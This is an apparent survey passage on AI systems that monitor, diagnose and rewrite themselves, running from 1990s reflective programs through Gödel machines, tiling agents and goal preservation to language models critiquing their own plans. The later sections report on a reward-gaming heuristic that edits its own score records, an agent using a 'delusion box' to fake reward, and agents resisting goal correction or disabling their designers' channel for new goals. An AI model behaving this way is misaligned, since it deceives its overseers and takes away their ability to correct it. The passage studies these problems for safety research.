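Eleni Stroulia and Ashok Goel, also at Georgia Tech, wanted a program to repair its reasoning steps too. Their program Autognostic, from the mid-1990s, describes a problem solver as an engineer might describe a machine, listing the solver's tasks, how each divides into smaller tasks, what information goes in and out, and how the output should relate to the input.

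One of the problem solvers that Autognostic monitored was Router, which planned routes on a street map divided into neighbourhoods. When a user gave Router a better route than its own, Autognostic worked through Router's tasks to find out why Router had not found that route. If the route used a street missing from the map, Autognostic added the street.

Sometimes Router's map was complete but its planning steps were flawed. A junction on a boundary belongs to two neighbourhoods, and choosing the wrong one can lead to a detour. Autognostic could add a step to Router that made this choice by a stated criterion, such as preferring a neighbourhood that contains both ends of the journey. This changes the planning procedure itself, so it can improve routes through streets unrelated to the failure.

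Cox and Ram found that Stroulia's list of failures resembled their own, although she treated the reasoner as a device and they treated it as something with goals and expectations. Both programs also received unusually helpful information about their failures. Meta-AQUA read in the story why the dog had barked, and the user showed Autognostic a better route. The cause of a failure is much harder to find when a traveller knows only that they arrived late.

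William Murdock and Goel extended this approach to programs that faced a new kind of task rather than a failure. *Model-Based Reflection for Agent Evolution* (Murdock, 2000) gives the example of a program designed to assemble devices that receives the goal of taking them apart. Its existing knowledge is relevant, but none of its procedures achieves the goal.

REM (Reflective Evolutionary Mind) runs programs that contain models of themselves. *Meta-Case-Based Reasoning*, a 2008 paper on the system, describes TMKL, the language for these models, which specify a program's tasks, its methods for performing them, and the knowledge the methods use. Given a new task, REM looks for a related task it already knows and changes that task's method according to how the two are related. For example, disassembly is the inverse of assembly, so REM can reverse the order of the assembly steps and replace each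 step with its opposite, such as screwing with unscrewing.

A model rarely specifies every detail. Murdock and Goel (2001) describe the problem as a balance between symbolic methods, which are efficient but need a lot of knowledge, and numerical methods, which are flexible but need a lot of computing. In REM, the model narrows the options, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) chooses among those that remain.

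Murdock and Goel tested REM on ADDAM, a disassembly program that now had to assemble things. They varied the number of boards in a roof and compared REM with two methods that did not use ADDAM's model, a general-purpose planner and reinforcement learning alone. The work these methods required grew much faster than REM's as the roof gained boards. A method that starts from nothing has to consider many possible sequences. Six boards can be placed in $6! = 720$ orders, even before any other choices are considered. REM took most of the order from the disassembly plan.

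This suggests that a good self-model can save a lot of search when a new task closely resembles an old one. But assembly and disassembly are very similar tasks, and the competing methods could not use ADDAM's experience, so the result does not show how well REM would do on a task with no close counterpart.

### Note, assess, guide

Michael Anderson, Donald Perlis and their colleagues at the University of Maryland looked for a form of self-monitoring that needed less detailed knowledge. They were concerned about brittleness, the tendency of programs to fail completely when conditions change slightly. One of their examples was a driverless car in a desert race that met a fence its sensors could not detect and kept trying to drive forward. It had no way of recognizing that its wheels were turning without moving it.

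The metacognitive loop has three stages. The program *notes* an anomaly when an expectation about its own performance fails. It *assesses* the anomaly by estimating how serious it is and what might have caused it. It then *guides* a response, which could be to ignore the problem, ask for help, adjust a setting, or relearn the task from the start.

Anderson, Tim Oates, Waiyian Chong and Perlis published a test of the loop with reinforcement learners in 2006. The learner moved around an eight-by-eight grid with rewards in two opposite corners. In one condition, the first corner was worth 10 points and the second was worth −10. After 10,000 turns, when the learner had a good policy (its rule for which way to move from each square), the experimenters swapped the two values and let it continue for 10,000 more. Other conditions used less drastic changes. The experimenters ran the test with three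 standard learning methods: Q-learning, SARSA and prioritised sweeping.

Q-learning shows why the swap causes trouble. The learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-term value of taking action $a$ in square $s$. After each move it receives a reward $r$, arrives in square $s'$, and updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

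where $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning and $\gamma$ the weight of future rewards. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, and ignore future rewards for simplicity. If entering the first corner has an estimate of 10 and now brings −10, one visit reduces the estimate to $10 + 0.5(-10 - 10) = 0$. The estimates for the squares leading to the corner are still high, however, so the learner keeps coming back until those fall too. Meanwhile it avoids the corner that has become valuable, because it learned to do so when that corner was costly. It may discover the change there only through an occasional random move.

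The learners with the metacognitive loop monitored the average reward per turn, the time between rewards, and the size of the reward in each place. The simplest version threw away its policy and started again when these repeatedly differed from what it expected. A more sensitive version estimated how much had changed. It did nothing about a slight change, explored more after a moderate one, and started over only when the change was large.

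After large changes, the learners with the loop did better than the same learners without it. Starting over was a poor response to small changes, because the old policy was still nearly right and learning a new one took time. The graded version avoided much of that delay, so the benefit depended on assessing changes as well as detecting them.

The loop discarded a policy that had stopped working, without detecting that the rewards had been swapped. This was enough because a new policy was easy to learn in a world of 64 squares. The loop also changed how much the learner explored, and therefore how it would learn next, which HACKER's debugger could not do.

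### Who wrote the self-model

All these programs relied on knowledge about themselves that a designer had written in advance. CHEF had a list of failure types with remedies, Meta-AQUA had failure patterns, and Router's designers supplied the description of its tasks. This limits what a program can repair. If the model of the chess program had left out its focus rules, the program would have traced the lost rook only to its threat rules and wrongly identified them as the fault, although they were working.

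Birnbaum and colleagues expected self-models to contain mistakes and proposed correcting them the same way as any other mistaken belief. A robot that overestimates how much it can lift will eventually drop something and can then revise its estimate. They point out that a planner can also change itself to make the model true. For example, a planner that wrongly assumes it checks for threats often enough can start checking more often. Both remedies still require the model to include the assumption.

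The argument for the failure lists is that a few abstract entries can cover many cases. Cox and Ram show that the pattern for the barking dog also fits a story in which a character called Lynn hits a ball. Meta-AQUA had associated hitting only with hurting, so it inferred that she wanted to hurt the ball, when in fact she wanted to move it. Cox and Ram accept that no general solution to blame assignment exists, and that Meta-AQUA needs a library covering the errors it could make.

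They also answer the objection that a simple decision tree, linking each failure directly to its remedy, could replace this introspection. When the dog barked at the rug, Meta-AQUA first appeared to lack an explanation. It detected that it had failed to retrieve an old one only when it tried to store a new one. A missing explanation and a failed retrieval produced the same symptom, so a tree that checked only the symptom would not have distinguished them. This answers the simplest version of the objection, although a programmer could add the memory check to the tree.

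Keeping traces, diagnosing failures and planning repairs also takes computing time. Cox and Ram suggest introspection when learning methods are likely to interfere with one another and a simpler response otherwise, but they had not tested this rule. The last stage of their learning algorithm, evaluating what the program had learned, was also "not implemented", so Meta-AQUA kept its repairs without checking them.

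The Maryland group made the most ambitious proposal for reducing the designer's work. From 2007 they developed a general version of the loop with three linked catalogues of signs of trouble, the kinds of failure that could cause them, and possible responses. A designer would connect a new program to the catalogues by specifying its expectations and the adjustments it could make. The group hypothesized that although programs can go wrong in countless ways, the general kinds of failure are few enough to list, much as Minsky and Papert had argued about infinite loops. The grid experiments could not test this hypothesis, because their designers had chosen the three expectations knowing that the rewards would change.

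## The theory of when to reflect and when to rewrite oneself (1989–2016)

Diagnosing a failure takes time that a program could spend acting. Cox and Ram had not tested their rule for when introspection is worthwhile. In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, at the University of California, Berkeley, had studied the more general question of when any further thinking is worthwhile. They treated each step of thinking as an action whose benefit could be weighed against the time it took, so a program could estimate whether to take the next step. Self-rewriting is harder to assess because a rewrite can affect everything the program does afterwards, including how it evaluates later rewrites.

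### The value of a computation

Suppose a program estimates that plan X is worth 10 and plan Y is worth 8. It can run a check that has a 20% chance of showing that X is worth only 3. If that happens, the program switches to Y and gets 8 instead of 3. Otherwise it carries out X, as it would have done without the check. The check is therefore worth 0.2 × (8 − 3) = 1 on average, so it is worth running only if the resources it uses are worth less than 1.

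The estimate of 10 already includes the possibility of the bad result. For 10 to be the right average, X must be worth 11.75 when the check finds nothing wrong, since 0.8 × 11.75 + 0.2 × 3 = 10. Running the check gives an expected value of 0.8 × 11.75 + 0.2 × 8 = 11, again a gain of 1.

Russell and Wefald made this calculation general in their 1991 book, *Do the Right Thing*, which Yaxin Liu (1999) summarises in *Rational Metareasoning*. Let $\alpha$ be the plan that looks best now and $\alpha_S$ the plan that will look best after a computation $S$. The value of the computation is

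$$V(S) = E\left[U(\alpha_S) - U(\alpha)\right] - C(S),$$

where $U$ is the worth of a plan, $C(S)$ is the cost of the time that the computation takes, and $E$ is the average over its possible results. If the computation re-examines the leading plan, and the best alternative is worth $\beta$, the benefit is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\beta} p(x)\,(\beta - x)\,dx,$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability density of the new estimate $x$. Only results below $\beta$ count. A check that could lower X to 8.5 at worst would be worth nothing, however much the program learned from it, because the program would still choose X. The same is true of a check on Y that could not raise it above 10.

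A program can use these values to control its own thinking. It repeatedly runs the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then it acts. Minton's formula for the utility problem involves a similar trade-off, but it applies to a stored rule, while this method applies to one computation at a time.

The idea of using decision theory to choose computations predates Russell and Wefald's work. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces it to 1968, when Matheson applied decision theory this way and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control a chess program.

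### Looking only one step ahead

The formula is hard to use because most computations do not settle a decision by themselves. Their value depends on what the program computes next, which in turn depends on their results. Russell and Wefald therefore made two simplifying assumptions. Under the meta-greedy assumption, the program compares single computations rather than sequences. Under the single-step assumption, it values each computation as if it had to act immediately afterwards.

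These assumptions can make a program stop too early. Suppose X is worth 10 and Y is worth 8, as before, but the program has two independent checks on X. Each is equally likely to raise the estimate by 1.5 or lower it by 1.5. One check can't bring X below 8.5, so under the single-step assumption both checks are worthless and the program acts at once. But there is a one-in-four chance that both checks lower the estimate, bringing X to 7, and the program would then choose Y. Running both checks is worth 0.25 × (8 − 7) = 0.25, so it would be worthwhile if each check reduced utility by 0.05.

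*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the example of deciding whether to evacuate a town when a tornado may be coming. One simulation may not give enough confidence to call off the evacuation, but two or more could. The one-step method works well when each further computation helps less than the one before, but it stops computing too soon when several computations help only in combination.

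Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step method calls for more thinking, the best possible method does too. The one-step method can therefore stop too early, but not too late. They also prove a limit on the average number of computations the best method runs. If perfect knowledge of the options would raise the expected payoff by 1 and each computation lowers it by 0.1, the limit is ten.

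A particular decision can take longer than that. In one of their examples, one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. The program can simulate the uncertain option, but a success followed by a failure returns its estimate to where it started. If another simulation was worthwhile before, it is still worthwhile, because the program cannot recover the time it has spent. A long run of balanced results is unlikely, but it could lead a program to spend more time on a decision than the decision was worth, even though it made no mistake at any step.

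The approximations worked well in games. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called the single-step assumption "untenable in general". Their Othello program still soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips positions that cannot affect the choice of move. Both programs used the same formula to judge positions, so the difference came from how they searched.

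A later version chose more precisely which positions to examine. Russell, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper from about 1990 that went online in 2013, reports two short matches:

| Opponent | Games won–lost | Positions examined by Russell's program | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, two moves deep | 8–8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Alpha-beta, six moves deep | 6–2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

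Twenty-four games are too few to measure the programs' relative strength precisely. The difference in search is clearer, since Russell's program examined about one-sixtieth as many positions in the second match, but these counts leave out the time the program spent calculating which positions were worth examining.

The same approximation has also worked in planning. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Lin, Kolobov and colleagues assumed that a planner would never think again after its current step. They acknowledged that the assumption overlooks later chances to improve the plan, but their algorithms still performed well.

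### Deciding how long to decide

If the time spent calculating the value of the original check reduces utility by more than 1, the program would have done better to carry out X immediately. It could first estimate whether the calculation was worthwhile, but that estimate would take time too, a problem known as the metareasoning regress.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The basic problem is to choose an amount. A fuller description includes choosing a method for working out the amount, and a still fuller one includes choosing a way to select that method. Each level seems to improve on the previous one for the same reason, so there is no obvious place to stop.

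The higher levels can also be harder than the lower ones. A program can examine ten positions in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orders, and finding the best order may take far longer than examining all ten. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, conclude that a program seldom has time to choose its computations optimally.

Some theorists tried to solve the whole hierarchy. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) showed that continuing the regress beyond every finite level leads to a model of all the options an agent perceives, including every way of thinking further about them. The agent can then consistently choose the option it considers best. Thorstad objects that this has little to do with the problem a limited agent faces. The effort of thinking rises quickly with each level, while the benefit soon shrinks, and no person or program works through an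 infinite series of levels. Lipman's result therefore answers the charge of inconsistency but doesn't provide a method a program can run.

A more practical response is to use very little computation to decide whether to think. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, proposes a monitor that only chooses whether to think or act, using a few simple cues such as how much is at stake. The program consults the monitor again after each bout of thinking. It can still reason about its own reasoning at any level, but it never has to deliberate about whether to consult the monitor, so the regress ends.

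Icard found in simulations that an agent could do better by matching its thinking time to the importance of the problem than by always thinking for the same length of time. He also cites research by Lagoudakis and colleagues, in which a simple rule that chose among three sorting methods by the length of the list was faster than any one of the methods alone. Both rules need little computing time, partly because neither calculates the value of a computation. But each works only for the kind of problem it was designed for, and Icard left the full monitor to future research. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) also argues that some metareasoning can be better than none and better than an attempt to do it perfectly.

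Russell and Subramanian changed what a designer should optimise. They looked for the best program that a given machine can run, which they called bounded optimality:

$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ measures how well program $l$ does on that machine in environment $E$. The best available program might always think for one second, even though half a second would be enough for some problems, because identifying those problems would take longer than it saved.

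This ends the regress for the running program by leaving the problem to its designer, who can spend months on it before the program starts. Russell and Subramanian showed that a designer can solve it for simple machines, such as a model of an automated mail sorter. A program that redesigns itself while it runs has to do the design work as well as its ordinary task, and searching for a better program takes time from both.

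### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how to write statements about a formal system within the system itself.

The machine starts with ordinary software for its task, such as a learning algorithm that controls a robot. It also has a proof searcher and a set of axioms, the statements from which its proofs begin. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting software, what is known about the environment, and the utility function. In Schmidhuber's main example, the utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

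$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right],$$

where $t$ is the present, $T$ is the end of its life and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$.

While the robot works, the searcher generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove a "target theorem" about each:

$$u(\text{make this rewrite now}) > u(\text{leave the software as it is}).$$

When the machine finds a proof, it makes the rewrite immediately. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. In a later summary, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber notes that a rewrite could destroy the searcher. That would be sensible if the machine could prove that it would lose more than it gained by searching further.

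The target theorem requires more than an improvement on the present software. Suppose the robot will earn 100 if it never changes, and a rewrite would raise this to 105. If the searcher would otherwise find a rewrite next week that brings the total to 108, even after the delay, then leaving the software alone for now is worth 108. Since 105 is less than 108, the inequality is false and the machine waits. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite that passes this test "globally optimal" because the comparison includes every alternative the present software might find later.

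This optimality is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the original proof searcher. If the axioms misdescribe the streets where the robot works, the robot can prove that a rewrite is useful and still do worse after making it. A different searcher might also have found a better rewrite sooner.

EURISKO installed changes to its own code before detecting the bugs they introduced, and its heuristic H59 raised its own score by editing the records. The Gödel machine is better protected against such failures. Only six instructions can alter a proof, and none of them can insert a false step, so a candidate rewrite cannot pass by tampering with the proof.

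### Why nobody has built a practical one

A proof that a rewrite will help requires a formal description of everything that could affect the result. A designer may be able to write one for a puzzle with fixed rules. For a robot in a city, the designer would have to describe traffic, weather and people in enough detail to support proofs, or at least state which patterns of events are possible.

Each proof also has to cover the machine's whole future, including what it would learn and how it might rewrite itself again. Such proofs could be very long, and the time needed to try every proof in order of length grows exponentially with the length. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, strings of 100 binary digits, and a useful proof would be much longer than 100 digits.

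Schmidhuber's searcher instead tests short programs that generate proofs, so it can find a long but regular proof much sooner. He shows that its running time grows at the best possible rate, but the result ignores constant factors and would hold even if the search took a trillion times longer than necessary. The machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to remove that delay, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find a proof that the rewrite would be beneficial.

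A machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful may miss some good rewrites, even with unlimited time. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and some of these may be about useful rewrites. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either", but programmers improve software every day without proofs, by changing it and running tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests for this reason.

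Tests provide weaker assurance. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) gives an example in which a program learns a rule about numbers by asking a teacher. The true rule answers "yes" if exactly one of a number's last two binary digits is 1. A wrong rule answers "yes" if the third digit from the end is 1. The two rules agree on 3, 5 and 6, so a program that had learned the wrong one would pass tests on those numbers but fail on 1.

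If the program has the background knowledge that the answer depends on those three digits in a particular way, it can choose three questions that identify the rule for certain. Lu proves that no general procedure can supply such knowledge for every possible program. A guarantee about a program's improvements may therefore need information that the program cannot work out for itself, though the result doesn't limit how much the program can improve in practice.

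### Trusting a successor

A program that rewrites itself repeatedly also has to approve versions that will make their own decisions. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, showed why this is difficult for a program that relies on proof. The paper describes agents that approve very similar successors, which approve similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

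The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let $T$ be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ contains a proof of $\varphi$". Löb's theorem states:

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi,$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". It seems harmless for a system to assert that whatever it proves is true. According to the theorem, however, $T$ can prove this about a particular statement only if it can already prove the statement itself.

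Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove in $T$ that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that also uses $T$ and follows the same rule.

1. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent needs a proof that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. The agent cannot check the successor's actions one by one. The successor is useful partly because it will find actions that the agent has not thought of.
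3. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that if the successor takes action $b$, then $T$ contains a proof that $b$ is safe.
4. To conclude that $b$ really is safe, the agent needs the further step $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(b)$.
5. If $T$ supplied that step for every action, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove every action safe, including harmful ones.

The Löbian obstacle is that the agent can't prove in general, from within $T$, that its successor is safe or that every proof in $T$ is correct, even if both are true. It also can't prove that its own future decisions will be safe, so it has no more reason to trust its future self than to trust an identical copy.

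An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. If the agent uses $T$ plus the axiom that everything $T$ proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses only $T$. That successor can then approve only agents that use still weaker systems. An agent that starts with 100 layers of such axioms can approve 100 generations, each less able to approve successors than the one before, whereas a self-improving agent should become more capable.

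Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed formal systems that avoid this decline. In one approach, each generation receives a slightly weaker guarantee, but the guarantee refers to a number whose value the system does not specify, so no generation can identify itself as the last. They considered these methods only a partial answer. They extended them crudely to uncertain environments but did not settle how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

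An agent could also relax its standard and require only that the successor act on proofs in $T$. It could check this by reading the successor's code, without proving that what $T$ proves is true. But every successor would then have to keep $T$, because the agent would have no grounds for approving a better system. Limiting proof length doesn't remove the problem by itself either, since a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

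A broader objection is that sensible agents do not need certainty, just as people trust their own later judgement without proving it sound. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would trust their successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, including some that choose a policy in advance for every situation they might meet.

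The case for proof is stronger when an agent will change itself many times. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the chance that they are still intact after a million changes is $(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 37%. This assumes that the risks are independent and that the agent never detects and reverses a bad change. Ordinary testing may therefore be enough for an agent that rewrites itself occasionally and keeps old versions, but not for one that rewrites itself constantly and without supervision.

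### Whether an agent would change its goals

Both Schmidhuber's machine and the tiling agents evaluate changes by a fixed goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable agent would usually try to keep its goal fixed. An agent whose goal is to deliver parcels can predict that it would deliver fewer if it lost that goal. Losing the goal is a bad outcome by the agent's present goal, so the agent has a reason to prevent it.

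Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent might care directly about what kind of goals it has. It might drop part of a complicated goal to save memory if that part applied only in very rare situations. It might also change its goal to influence others who could inspect its code, for example by becoming vengeful to deter attacks.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied self-modification formally in 2011, using idealised agents with unlimited computing power. In their Simpleton Gambit test, the environment offers an agent a large benefit if it turns itself into a simpleton that always takes the same action. An agent that cares only about reward would accept, because it places no value on staying intelligent. In related work, they gave agents a "delusion box" that let them alter their own observations. A reward-maximising agent would use the box to show itself the highest reward, but a knowledge-seeking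 agent would not, because it could learn nothing about the world from observations it had written itself.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to remove this temptation in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent's utility depends on its model of the world and not directly on what it observes. If the robot's goal concerns where the parcels are, a false picture of delivered parcels gains it nothing. Hibbard also proved that such an agent would not change its utility function to make the delusion attractive, provided that it evaluates the change by its current utility function and changes itself only for a definite improvement.

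*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, showed how much depends on that condition. In their model, each action has two parts, one that affects the world and another that sets the agent's next policy or its next utility function. Let $u_t$ be the agent's utility function now, $u_k$ the one it will have at a later time $k$, and $h_k$ everything that has happened by then. With $\gamma$ as the weight of future outcomes, the agent could value its future in either of these ways:

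$$\text{by future utility: } E\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_k(h_k)\right], \qquad \text{by present utility: } E\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right].$$

The formulas differ in only one subscript. Suppose the robot's goal gives it one point per parcel delivered, and it will deliver 100 parcels if it keeps that goal. It could replace this goal with one that gives it 1,000 points for standing still.

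| How the robot judges the change | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By future utility | 100 | 1,000 | Change |
| By present utility, but without predicting how the change will affect its behaviour | 100 | 100 | Either |
| By present utility, with that prediction | 100 | 0 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues call an agent "hedonistic" if it judges outcomes by its future utility function. Such an agent will adopt whatever goal is easiest to satisfy. The agent in the middle row has no incentive to change its goal, but it could do so for a trivial advantage, such as a little free memory, because it does not foresee the consequences. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent predicts how a change will affect its own behaviour and judges those effects by its current utility function.

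Koch asked which criterion approves a new criterion, and according to this result it is the present one. The result does not show that the present criterion is good. It also covers only the choices of an ideal agent, and a real robot that intended to keep its goal could still damage it with a faulty edit. Everitt and colleagues also left out changes to an agent's beliefs, which could make it act very differently without changing its goal.

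Preserving a goal is a disadvantage if the designers chose the wrong one. Suppose they discover that the robot damages parcels by rushing, and they want to give it a new goal under which it will deliver 80 parcels intact. The robot would lose 20 points by its present utility, so it has a reason to resist the correction. Armstrong suggested compensating such an agent with exactly the 20 points it would lose, so that it is indifferent to the correction. Nate Soares and colleagues, also at MIRI, pointed out in 2015 that an indifferent agent has no reason to obstruct the correction but also no reason to keep the correction mechanism working. If the robot could save a little power by disconnecting the radio through which its designers send new goals, it would do so.

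## Language models that check and correct their own plans (2022–2026)

A language model can attempt every part of HACKER's job without a library of programming tricks. One model can write a plan, criticize it and correct it, because all three can be expressed as text. Since about 2022, researchers have built many systems that work this way. Unlike the Gödel machine, these systems do not require a proof before making a change, and they usually change the plan rather than the planner.

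In the three-block problem, where C starts on A and the goal is A on B on C, the basic loop might run as follows:

1. The model writes a plan: put B on C, then A on B.
2. It receives its own plan with an instruction to look for mistakes, and replies that A cannot move because C is on top of it.
3. It receives this criticism and writes a new plan that starts by moving C to the table.
4. The loop repeats until the model finds no more faults or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

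Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, extended the loop across several attempts at a task. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) describes such agents as using verbal feedback and a memory of past episodes to improve later attempts. An agent that failed at the blocks might store the note "clear A before putting B on C" and read it before trying again.

HACKER's failure signal was an error message from the blocks world, and it was always correct. In the loop above, the signal comes from the model that made the mistake. The model might miss the block on A or reject a legal move. The alternative is an outside check, such as a simulator, a software test or a plan validator. A validator steps through the plan, checks that each action's preconditions hold, and then checks that the plan reaches the goal. It is sound if it never approves a faulty plan.

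A poor critic can make plans worse. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a model writes 100 plans, of which 60 work. As its own critic, it objects to half of the 40 faulty plans and 30% of the working ones. It then revises the plans it objected to, fixing a quarter of the faulty ones and breaking half of the working ones. The model gains 40 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 5 working plans and loses 60 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9, which leaves 56. With a validator that objects to all the faulty plans and none of the working ones, the same model would gain 40 × 0.25 = 10 and finish with 70.

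### Testing the critic apart from the planner

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to improve its first answer without outside feedback. The models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning this way, and sometimes performed worse after trying.

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University asked whether language models could plan better by criticizing their own plans. According to *Governance Records as Supervision*, the group's later work on self-verification found that this criticism could make a model's planning worse, and that the gains came from a sound outside verifier. The group had also found that models planned poorly on their own but could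 use a validator's objections when given them as a new prompt.

Much of the trouble in these results comes from the model acting as critic, since the same kind of model does better when a reliable program criticises the plans instead. However, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) claims that models can plan better by criticising their own plans.

A good critic is also not enough if the model cannot act on its feedback. *Governance Records as Supervision* tested replanning in the blocks world with a validator called VAL. Specific feedback about the remaining faults occasionally fixed a plan that was nearly right, but it did not reliably produce good plans. In the invented example, the model would then fix far fewer than a quarter of its faulty plans, so even a perfect validator would add little.

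### When the criticism moves inside the model

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and often criticise and revise a plan within it. Liu and colleagues cite analyses in which this reflection is associated with higher accuracy, but also work by Lu and colleagues in which faulty reflection reinforced a model's errors and left it highly confident in them. Model size also seems to matter, as Advani found that reasoning models with fewer than about 7 to 9 billion parameters could correct some of their errors when told to reflect, but often introduced new ones.

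*SafeInferCom* (2026) uses an outside verifier to check a reasoning model's plan for a robot's task while the model is still planning. The model continues if the unfinished plan is safe and receives a specific correction if it breaks a rule. If the errors persist, the model has to plan again. The system stops the model as soon as the verifier confirms that a plan is valid.

Stopping early helps because a model can write a valid plan partway through its reasoning and then replace it with a faulty one. To separate this benefit from that of the corrections, the experiment includes a version that stops at the first valid plan but gives the model no feedback. It also includes the older loop, in which the verifier checks each plan only after the model finishes it, for up to three rounds.

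On the same benchmarks, Fast Downward, a conventional planner that searches through formally described actions, solves every problem. A validator needs a formal description of the actions, and a conventional planner can often use that description to find a plan by itself, which raises the question of whether the language model is needed. *SafeInferCom* argues that the language model adds flexibility in interpreting the task. Checking a plan is also much easier than finding one, so a validator can still be useful on problems too large for a conventional planner to search.

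### How well models judge their own work

Most tasks have no validator, so an agent has to rely partly on the model's confidence in its own work. Researchers assess this confidence by its calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate, and its metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose two models each write ten plans, of which six work:

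| | Confidence in the 6 working plans | Confidence in the 4 faulty plans | Average confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 95% | 85% | 91% | 60% |

Model B is more useful than Model A for detecting failures, even though A is perfectly calibrated and B is badly overconfident. An agent that rechecked every plan to which B assigned less than 90% confidence would find all four faulty plans and recheck no others. A's confidence does not help the agent choose which plans to check.

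Sensitivity also depends on how good a model is at the task, so researchers often divide one by the other:

$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}.$$

$d'$ measures how well the model tells the possible answers apart, and meta-$d'$ measures, on the same scale, how well its confidence tells its right answers from its wrong ones. A meta-$d'$/$d'$ ratio of 1 means the confidence reflects all the evidence that went into the answer, and a lower ratio means it leaves some of that evidence out.

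In the studies that Liu and colleagues review, models' sensitivity is generally weak to moderate. Dai asked leading models, including GPT-5.2, to state their confidence and obtained ratios of roughly 0.62 to 0.92. Part of the weakness came from how the models reported their confidence. On a scale of 0 to 100, more than three-quarters of the answers fell on three values, and a scale of 0 to 20 gave consistently better results.

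Wang and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to the words in its answer, instead of using self-reports. Their ratios were higher, at about 0.85 to 1.05. This suggests that a model can contain more information about its likely errors than it reports. However, the two studies are hard to compare because Wang and colleagues tested only small models on short questions.

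Models that reason better have not reliably been better at monitoring themselves. Barkan and colleagues found that leading models could predict their own success better than chance, but their predictions did not improve as a task became more familiar. Reasoning models predicted their success no better than other models did. Sha and colleagues found that long chains of reasoning improved performance but made it harder for a model to judge its own answer. They tested only digit-manipulation tasks, so the same may not hold for planning.

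Cash and colleagues found that models were mostly overconfident and, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence after seeing how they had done. Cash and Oppenheimer asked models to explain how much weight they had given each factor in a decision. GPT-5 did about as well as people, but the older GPT-4o did not show this ability.

Even accurate monitoring is useful only if it changes what the model does next. Nelson and Narens's distinction between monitoring and control matters here because models often contain information that predicts failure but do not adjust their behaviour to it. Liu and colleagues also point out that the more exact measures usually require a fixed set of possible answers. A plan has no such set, so these experiments provide little direct evidence of how well a model can judge a twenty-step plan.

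### Detecting that a plan is going nowhere

An agent that acts on a phone, in a game or through a robot receives evidence from outside the model after every action, so its designers can write ordinary code to check for signs of trouble.

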